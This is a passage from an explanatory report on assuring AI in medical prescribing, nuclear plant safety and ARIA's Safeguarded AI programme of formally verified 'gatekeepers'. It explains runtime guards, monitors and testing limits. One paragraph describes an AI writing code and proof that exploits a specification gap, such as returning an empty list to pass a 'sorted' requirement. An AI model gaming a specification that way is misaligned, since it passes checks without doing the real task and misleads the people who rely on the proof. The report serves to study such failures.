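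The list of permitted treatments protects patients regardless of the AI's record. For example, Nolla's AI may not prescribe isotretinoin, a pill for severe acne that can cause serious birth defects. If a simple program rejects any order not on the list, it acts as a runtime guard, which engineers can check without exposing patients to risk.

The list limits the harm a treatment can do, but a permitted cream can still be dangerous if it goes to someone who needed a biopsy, because another condition may go untreated.

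The combination is still sensible for acne. The list keeps the worst direct harms mild, and 500 patients are enough to measure mild harms. Both are needed, because a few hundred patients treated without problems could not justify letting an AI start people on blood thinners, and a list of gentle creams would be of little use if the AI chose the wrong one half the time.

Doctronic's list gives much less protection, because many of the medicines on it can kill. That pilot relies instead on a clinician having already chosen the medicine and the dose. This is good evidence that the prescription was right when it was written, but the AI still has to work out whether it remains right. The Office says of its pilots that "the harder that harm is to undo, the less willing we are" to test them. By that standard, the Office should be slow to let Doctronic's blood thinners out of the first phase, even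 after 250 good results.

Fadul would like Nolla to treat patients from the age of 13, and sees promise in urinary infections and influenza. The company is also exploring birth control, for which evidence from treating acne would not be enough. Contraceptive pills containing oestrogen cause blood clots in fewer than one in 1,000 users a year, and the prescriber's main job is to identify women at higher risk, such as older smokers. Even if the AI failed to identify any of them, there would probably be no clots among 500 patients followed for a year. Nolla would therefore have to test the screening directly, on thousands of cases in which the right answer is to refuse, before prescribing the pill to any patient.

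## AI in nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators are letting AI start with the tasks where mistakes matter least, much as Utah began its newest pilot with acne creams because their worst effects are mild. The regulators have more reason to be careful, because a serious reactor accident can leave land uninhabitable for decades and people who live nearby have no practical way to refuse the risk. In many plants AI now searches documents or predicts when equipment will wear out, but it appears to have no part in emergency shutdowns at any commercial reactor.

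### Protection, control and support

A plant's control systems keep the reactor running normally, for example by adjusting its power. A separate protection system monitors quantities such as pressure and temperature, and automatically shuts the reactor down when one of them crosses a fixed limit. Support systems, such as maintenance databases, affect the reactor only through what people do with the information they provide.

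Engineers classify each function by its importance to safety. In the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) scheme, the most important functions, including emergency shutdown, are category A, and less important ones are B or C. Software for category A must meet the strictest standard.

Under IEC 61508, the general safety standard on which the nuclear ones are based, engineers can claim at best one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, for an ordinary control system. For a protection system, they instead estimate how often it fails on demand, meaning when the reactor needs to shut down. They can usually claim no better than about one failure in 10,000 demands for a single computer-based system. At these rates, if control failures cause all the demands and nothing that breaks the control system also breaks the protection system, both will fail together about once in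 114,000 years.

This target is much easier to test than an airliner's. Under the 3/*n* bound, engineers need 30,000 failure-free demands, which they can simulate, whereas nobody can test flight software for the three billion hours it would need. However, the simulated demands have to resemble the real ones, and the regulators see other problems with using AI for reactor protection.

### What regulators find difficult

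The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), which sorts uses of AI by how much a failure would matter and how independently the AI acts. Control and protection can be the hardest uses on both counts, because nobody may have time to check the AI's output before it takes effect. Engineers have time to check when an AI helps design a safety system, but an error they miss could be just as serious.

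The regulators say that no method exists for quantifying how likely an AI component is to fail, so a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands would have no basis. They prefer to base their confidence on the rest of the system, by using the simplest suitable technology, limiting the AI's outputs with conventional equipment and keeping several independent layers of defence. They expect that using AI at all would be very hard to justify for some functions.

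Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) then commissioned *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) from the consultancy Adelard. Bloomfield helped to found Adelard, so the paper's agreement with him and Rushby is not independent support for their view. The paper explains that British regulators expect two kinds of evidence for a computer-based safety system: that its developers did excellent work at every stage, and that independent assessors have found it fit for its purpose. AI makes both harder to provide, for three main reasons.

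- **Missing specifications.** As with other learned systems, reviewers have no complete written statement of what the AI should do. "Shut down if the pressure exceeds this limit" is a clear specification, but ordinary code can carry it out. Engineers would want AI for subtler jobs that are much harder to specify, such as recognising a dangerous combination of normal-looking readings.
- **Opaque decisions.** Reactor operators can memorise the logic of a conventional circuit and notice when it misbehaves. Neither they nor independent assessors can do this with a large neural network.
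- **Difficult hazard analysis.** Engineers normally trace how a fault in one component would affect the others. Adelard considers it essentially impossible to work out systematically which inputs would make an AI fail. Surprises are more likely when the inputs are unusual, for instance because another component has failed, and that is also when a reactor is most likely to need its protection system.

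The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has been more concerned with whether its rules allow for the use of AI. It commissioned a review of more than 500 regulatory guides, and Nuclear Engineering International reports that 71 of them had potential gaps. The most common kind involved periodic testing and monitoring, because the guides were written on the assumption that people would do this work. Most regulations would permit calculations by AI, but those on emergency core cooling and fractures in metal call for physics-based models.

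The NRC considers its framework generally sufficient. Dennis (2025) reports in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* that NRC staff put new regulations among their least preferred options and favoured guidance on particular uses, starting with those likely to come first. This is consistent with the joint paper, because rules can allow an AI safety function even if nobody yet knows how to produce the evidence for one.

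### One fault in every copy

Protection systems usually have several channels that do the same job. Suppose a plant has four, any two can shut down the reactor, and each fails once in 100 demands. If the failures are independent, three or more channels will fail together only about once in 250,000 demands. But if all four channels run the same neural network on the same readings, and the failures come from situations the network misreads, all four will fail together once in 100 demands, and the extra channels will add no protection.

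Conventional software has this problem too. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) cites research identifying faults shared by identical copies as the main cause of joint failures in digital nuclear systems. But engineers have a better chance of finding the fault in conventional software by reading the code. According to the regulators' joint paper, copies of an AI at different plants could also share a fault. A fleet that standardises on one AI gains experience faster, but every plant in it may be vulnerable to the same situation.

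### What plants use AI for

According to ORNL's *Frontier supercomputer ushers in new era of nuclear AI*, Diablo Canyon in California was the first US plant to use generative AI. The American Nuclear Society's *PG&E launches AI solution at Diablo Canyon* says the tool aimed to cut searches of the plant's documents from hours to seconds. The Markup's *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used at a nuclear* (2025) reports that the supplier, Atomic Canyon, started by downloading about 53 million pages of public NRC records.

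In August 2026, Atomic Canyon and three industry groups made a similar assistant, NIVA, available across the US fleet after a six-month pilot. It answers questions from industry documents and finds earlier events that resemble a current problem. Operators of nearly all 94 US reactors have had the chance to integrate AI into their operations, and most have done so, according to an IEEE Spectrum report quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026).

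The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* describes many other uses and reports that most proposed ones are still in pilot phases.

| Use of AI | Stage | What could catch a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Searching documents | In use | Staff who read the source |
| Sorting reports of plant problems by severity | In use at several plants | Staff who review the reports |
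| Predicting when equipment needs maintenance | In use at some utilities | Engineers, or the equipment failing |
| Forecasting conditions in the reactor core | In use for planning refuelling | Measurements once the reactor is running |
| Finding flaws in ultrasonic scans of metal parts | Field trials | An inspector who reviews the scans |
| Helping operators diagnose faults | Simulator trials | The operators and the protection system |

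None of these systems replaces the protection system. A plant can automate more of its operation without AI, because automatic systems can follow fixed rules, as protection systems do. In September, Patel (2026) reported in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* that engineers at Purdue University had adjusted a reactor's power remotely and automatically, a first in the United States.

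### How iteration still happens

Regulators have tried sandboxes, in which they and companies work through a proposed use of AI before anyone installs it. The first in the nuclear industry was British. World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector* describes its two cases, which were using AI to choose what maintenance a plant needs and to operate robots in constrained spaces. An international project called RegLab has since examined an AI that looks for anomalies in live plant data.

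RegLab's participants wrote a mock safety case and tried to find its weaknesses. They concluded that where safety depended heavily on an AI, its ability to explain its output would not be enough, according to OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*. They also considered using AI to justify running a plant closer to its operating limits. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that for such decisions they suggested checking the AI's output against physics models or fixed rules, or using the AI only as a second analysis alongside conventional methods.

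A sandbox exposes nobody to risk and can reveal gaps in the safety argument, but it cannot show how often the AI is wrong because the system is hypothetical. A plant can measure the error rate by running an AI alongside its existing system without giving it control, as in shadow mode.

Core forecasting shows how well iteration can work when predictions can soon be checked against measurements. Before refuelling a boiling water reactor, engineers must predict how close the fuel will come to its thermal limits. Conventional predictions differ from what the instruments later measure, and a neural network trained on past cycles corrects for the difference. If the network is wrong, the measurements reveal the error, and the plant may have to reduce power or refuel early, which is expensive but leaves the reactor's safety limits unchanged.

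Using AI for some low-consequence tasks also makes people safer. The joint paper gives the example of AI replacing workers who handle radioactive material in a sealed glove box. The risk that the AI damages the box may be negligible compared with the radiation dose the workers avoid, and in this case the workers both bear most of the risk and get the benefit.

### Whether low-risk success is evidence for a safety function

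Using AI for maintenance plausibly helps a nuclear plant prepare to use it in safety functions. The plant has to record its sensor data properly, and a safety function might need the same data. Staff learn how AI fails, and regulators learn what to ask. A development team's repeated success also gives some reason to trust its methods, provided that the next system resembles the earlier ones.

That condition is hard to meet. The joint paper warns against assuming that an AI trained to spot fires in an ordinary building will work in a room full of safety equipment, or that one trained on one type of weld can inspect another. If experience may not transfer between two types of weld, success at searching documents is very weak evidence that an AI will correctly decide when to shut down a reactor. A clean record would also be partly due to the people who correct the AI's advice, as with Tesla's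 supervised driving.

Running the proposed safety function without giving it control of the reactor would produce much more relevant evidence, but too slowly. Suppose all 94 US reactors ran it this way for ten years, and each needed to shut down once a year. Even if the AI recognised all 940 demands, its failure rate could still be as high as one in 300, about 30 times worse than the usual target. Nearly all of those shutdowns would also be for ordinary faults rather than the rare accidents that matter most.

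Developers can add simulated accidents to the tests, and will probably have to train the AI on them too, because real accidents are scarce. But if the simulator gets the physics of an accident wrong, the AI may learn the same mistake and still pass 30,000 tests based on the same simulator.

Success in low-risk uses therefore supports another small step. A sensible one would be an AI that can trigger a shutdown but never prevent one. The existing protection system would remain as reliable as before, and the AI might detect a problem that the fixed limits miss. The operator could not claim any particular reliability for the AI and would have to make sure it did not cause too many false shutdowns. But the operator would see how the AI behaves in reactor protection.

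### Advice that affects safety

An AI can make a plant less safe even if it has no formal safety role. In one example from the joint paper, an AI analyses a plant's maintenance data and recommends doing less work on the turbine. The turbine then stops unexpectedly more often, and each time the reactor may have to shut down. If this raises the number of shutdowns from one a year to two, a protection system that fails once in 10,000 demands will fail about once in 5,000 years instead of once in 10,000 years, even though the system itself has not changed.

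Trey Lauderdale, Atomic Canyon's chief executive, does not expect AI to make operating decisions at nuclear plants even in the long term, according to 凤凰网's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026). But Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) says the AI assistant NIVA is meant to support "more informed decision-making and problem-solving", and Atomic Canyon planned to pilot a troubleshooting feature later in 2026, according to iGrow News' *Nuclear & Fusion Partnerships* (2026). Suppose an engineer asks whether a pump has made a certain noise before, and NIVA finds three cases with a harmless cause but misses a fourth in which the pump later failed. The engineer can check the three cases because NIVA cites its sources, but those citations would not reveal the fourth. Engineers at other plants may get the same incomplete answer.

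The joint paper also warns that plant staff may grow complacent, as drivers do with a car that rarely makes mistakes. Adelard adds that a company may keep a person in the loop as a "liability sink", who takes the blame for AI errors they could not practically have spotted.

Plants can test how an AI's advice affects operators. The IAEA mentions an AI that helps operators diagnose faults, which crews tried on a full-scale simulator with positive results. Such trials should also include some deliberately wrong advice, because a crew that does better with good advice may do worse than an unaided crew when the advice is bad.

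## The Safeguarded AI programme and machine-checked proof

The nuclear regulators know of no method for working out how likely an AI component is to fail. In 2024 a British funding agency, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), set out to develop one through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA says the programme originally aimed to give AI quantitative safety guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. It has since dropped its main funding round for physical systems and now pays mostly for tools and for proofs that software is secure. Meanwhile, AI has become very good at writing such proofs, which could make prior analysis much faster.

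### The gatekeeper

The programme's founding thesis, by Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, starts from the weakness of testing, which cannot cover everything that users will try. David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, wanted a guarantee that covers an infinite range of starting conditions. The design has three parts, a combination that its proponents call "guaranteed safe" AI:

- A world model describes the relevant part of the world in mathematics, including what is uncertain about it.
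- A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. It might limit the probability that an AI controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if the controller had done nothing.
- A verifier checks a proof that the controller meets the specification in the world model.

AI helps experts write the world model and searches for the proof. Nobody has to trust the AI's reasoning, because the proof comes as a certificate with enough detail for a simple program to check, and engineers can verify that program by hand. People still have to audit the world model and the specification. Dalrymple calls the whole arrangement a gatekeeper because an AI controller has to get past it before anyone uses the controller.

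### Keeping a battery within limits

Suppose an AI controller buys and sells electricity using a 100 kWh battery, which wears out quickly if its charge leaves the range from 10 to 90 kWh. Every 15 minutes the controller chooses an amount *u* to add, which is negative if it is selling. Local demand is hard to forecast, so the real change may differ from *u* by an amount *w* of up to 2 kWh either way.

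1. The world model is: next charge = E + u + w, where *E* is the present charge and *w* is between −2 and 2.
2. The specification is that the charge always stays between 10 and 90.
3. The AI proposes a certificate: whenever *E* is between 10 and 90, the controller picks *u* so that E + u is between 12 and 88.
4. The verifier checks that this is true of the controller. If so, the next charge is at least 12 − 2 = 10 and at most 88 + 2 = 90. The same argument applies to the step after that, so a battery that starts within the limits stays within them forever.

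If the controller is a neural network that also takes prices as an input, the verifier has to check the third step for every price, using methods like those for collision avoidance networks. It might find that at 85 kWh and a very low price, the network buys another 6 kWh. The developers then retrain the network or have a backup controller take over whenever the network's command fails the check. A backup that always moves the charge 5 kWh towards the middle passes the check easily.

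Anyone can find the certificate in this case. For a national grid with thousands of generators, finding one might be extremely hard, even though checking it is quick. Dalrymple wanted AI to find such certificates.

### Why ARIA changed course

Dalrymple's list of possible uses included balancing electricity grids, controlling medical devices, optimising clinical trials and flying aircraft. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (April 2025) reported that nine teams across the UK were working on guarantees for such uses.

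That November, ARIA made its first cancellation, dropping a plan to give £18 million to a single organisation to adapt leading AI models to the gatekeeper's tasks. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than expected, so models would probably soon be able to do these tasks without being adapted. Dalrymple told colleagues that ARIA would more likely than not reject every applicant, and the agency's chief technology officer suggested stopping the process immediately.

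The next funding round for physical systems went the same way in 2026. ARIA had hoped that successful demonstrations would persuade the world to use powerful AI only through gatekeepers. That made sense while it seemed possible that developers would not release high-risk AI openly. The programme's page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, says that rapid progress has falsified this hypothesis. The revised thesis of May 2026, by Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, adds that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. (Nora Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as director.)

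| Original part | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Tools for writing models and specifications and checking proofs | Expanded, with the £18 million from the cancelled part |
| Adapting leading AI models to the task | Cancelled |
| Uses in energy, transport, medicine and other physical systems | Existing projects run to completion; no second round |
| Cybersecurity, added in 2026 | Eight projects with £22 million |

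ARIA stopped before finding out whether the gatekeeper design could guarantee the safety of a physical system in real use, and none of these reasons is that the gatekeeper failed. Ammann still lists energy, transport and medical devices as areas to move into when the tools are ready, but the programme ends in late 2027, and she has not decided whether to open another round for applications that year. Those industries may get some of the benefit indirectly. Dalrymple's favoured demonstration was a proven firewall for power grids and air traffic control, whose equipment now often communicates over the internet.

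### Millions of lines of proof

Until recently, proving that a program meets its specification took so long that hardly anyone did it. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating system core for critical equipment. According to ARIA's cybersecurity call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), verifying its 9,300 lines took about 27 person-years, or a year of work for every 340 lines. Some of this work still takes experts years. In August 2026 Proofcraft (2026), a company that specialises in seL4, finished the proof that seL4 keeps data confidential on one family of processors, more than two years after proving that the code works correctly on them.

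AI is now producing proofs on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its Claude models, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*). They apply to the compiled code that a computer runs, so a compiler error could not undermine them.

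In November, Google DeepMind did something similar for Signal, the encrypted messaging service. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, report that AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof about Signal's encryption code. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in the announcement *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, give the figure as "over three million". Among other things, the agents proved that an attacker who breaks into a conversation cannot read its earlier messages. A small checking program accepted each proof only if it was valid for the specification people had approved.

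People need to trust about 26,000 lines, which contain the specifications and a model of how the processor behaves, but nobody needs to read the 6.5 million lines. The 26,000 lines are still nearly three times the length of the seL4 code, and a mistake in them could make a valid proof worthless.

### What cheap proof speeds up

Checking even a one-line change to flight software is slow and expensive. If an AI could prove the new version correct overnight, a company might be able to change certified software almost as often as an app developer changes an app. The choice between careful analysis and fast improvement would then matter much less.

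This works best when the specification stays the same. If the battery's owner retrains the controller for a new electricity tariff, the limits and the world model do not change, so the AI only has to prove the same property of the new network. The owner gets a complete new proof with each version, whereas a robotaxi company that updates its software cannot simply carry over its failure-free miles.

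A machine-checked proof that no detection rule could make CrowdStrike's software read past the end of a list would have prevented the company's outage without slowing its frequent updates. If such proofs were easy to produce, a company could rule out that whole class of mistake throughout its code in advance.

An AI that writes proofs would shorten only part of the work of changing a specification. Suppose a change takes 100 days, of which engineers spend 70 checking the code and 30 on hazards, requirements and the regulator's questions. If AI reduces the 70 days to one, the change still takes 31 days. Boeing's decision to let MCAS act at lower speeds was a change of this kind, and such an AI would not have reduced the work of repeating the hazard analysis.

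Machine-checked proof may reduce costs for airliners more than it improves their safety, since their accidents have not come from failures to verify code. The safety gain should be larger for software that was previously too expensive to verify.

The new proofs also concern ordinary code, and do not solve the problem of how to specify a pedestrian in terms of pixels. They could still help with learned systems by making runtime guards cheaper. Ammann envisages engineers certifying a main controller, a monitor and a backup as one system. Waymo's school bus fault suggests another use. A company could try to prove that once its software has identified a stopped school bus with flashing lights, no other rule will make the car drive on. An attempt to prove this for the September 2025 version should have failed and exposed the fault. The proof would not have helped in January 2026, when a remote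 assistant told the car that there was no such bus.

### Three steps out of eight

Bloomfield and Rushby treat guaranteed safe AI as an exception among proposals for AI safety. Most proposals rely on weak tests and on adjusting the model itself, an approach they compare to a fox guarding the henhouse. But they find that guaranteed safe AI covers only three of the eight steps engineers use to assure an aircraft system: describing the environment, writing the safety requirements and verifying the result. It doesn't explicitly include hazard analysis, validation of the requirements or the overall assurance case. They concede that these steps may be implicit, but consider them the most difficult and the most prone to failure.

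A lithium battery can overheat and catch fire while its charge is at an acceptable 60 kWh. The specification does not include temperature, so the proof would still be valid if this happened.

An AI that writes both the code and the proof may also exploit a gap in the specification. If engineers ask for a program that sorts a list, but specify only that the output must be in order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. Dalrymple argues that a proof checker is much harder to cheat than a set of tests, because the AI has to prove that its code meets the specification in every case. This prevents the AI from writing code that works only on the tested cases, but code that exploits a gap in the specification can still be proved to meet it.

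People who work on verification mostly accept this. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), two employees of a verification company, write in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications and models. Their company sells help with both, but Ammann agrees, writing in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that a proof is only as strong as its specification and the assumptions beneath it.

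ARIA has two replies. The first is to build tools that help people question a specification by showing them unusual cases and hidden assumptions, and by drawing out knowledge that operators have never written down. These tools would support hazard analysis, though a person would still have to think of hazards such as fire.

ARIA's cybersecurity projects also have experts attack the verified components. Each team spends six weeks building and verifying a component, an independent team spends the seventh trying to break it, and the builders spend the eighth learning from the attack and choosing their next target. The call for proposals acknowledges that a specification may be incomplete and that real attacks may fall outside the ones the builders considered. There is a good precedent in an earlier American programme, whose verified software withstood expert attackers even when it ran on a helicopter.

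This mixture of analysis and iteration is sensible because the early failures happen in a laboratory. It suits cybersecurity particularly well, since attackers can try thousands of things in a week without hurting anyone. Power grids are harder to test this way because their most dangerous combination of weather and broken equipment may not occur for decades.

### Whether the world model is true

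Suppose the specification is complete, but on a very hot day demand exceeds the forecast by 3 kWh. If the controller was aiming for a charge of 12 kWh, the charge falls to 9. The proof contained no error, but it assumed that demand would differ from the forecast by at most 2 kWh.

Proponents reply that a world model does not have to be exact as long as reality stays within its bounds. Ammann wants models that can express a range without claiming to know how likely each value is. The battery's engineers could allow for errors of up to 5 kWh, and the controller would then have to aim for between 15 and 85 kWh, a range of 70 kWh instead of 76. Engineers can nearly always make a proof safer by assuming less, but if they assume too little, the controller will be able to do almost nothing useful.

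Both versions of the thesis also include monitoring during operation, which compares incoming data with the world model. An error of 3 kWh would show that the model was wrong, and the backup could take over. But the charge would already be at 9 kWh by then, so monitoring needs a margin as well. If the controller aims to keep the charge between 15 and 85 kWh and the alarm sounds at any error above 2 kWh, the battery can stay within its safe limits after a first error of up to 5 kWh.

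As another protection, Dalrymple planned to choose early applications that scientists already understand and can measure, where the difficulty is that "there's just a lot of moving parts". A power grid fits that description much better than a city street.

Cybersecurity suits the programme's approach even better, because the world model is mostly a description of a processor. ARIA argues that the ways to attack software through a wire are bounded and could in principle be fully described, but admits that manufacturers usually define a processor's behaviour in hundreds of pages of sometimes ambiguous prose. Engineers can, however, check the model by running millions of instructions on a real chip and comparing the results, which they cannot do for a reactor accident. Success with software will therefore be encouraging evidence for proofs, but will provide little evidence about models of the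 physical world.

Some parts of a physical model can come only from operating evidence. Suppose the battery's engineers claim that the forecast is wrong by more than 2 kWh at most once in a million quarter-hours. A year has about 35,000 quarter-hours, so from that claim they can prove that the chance of leaving the limits in a year is at most 3.5 percent. To support the one-in-a-million figure with 95 percent confidence, they would need three million quarter-hours without a larger error, or 86 years of records from one battery. A thousand batteries would provide that much data in a month, but if the month was mild, the data would not show what happens in a heatwave.
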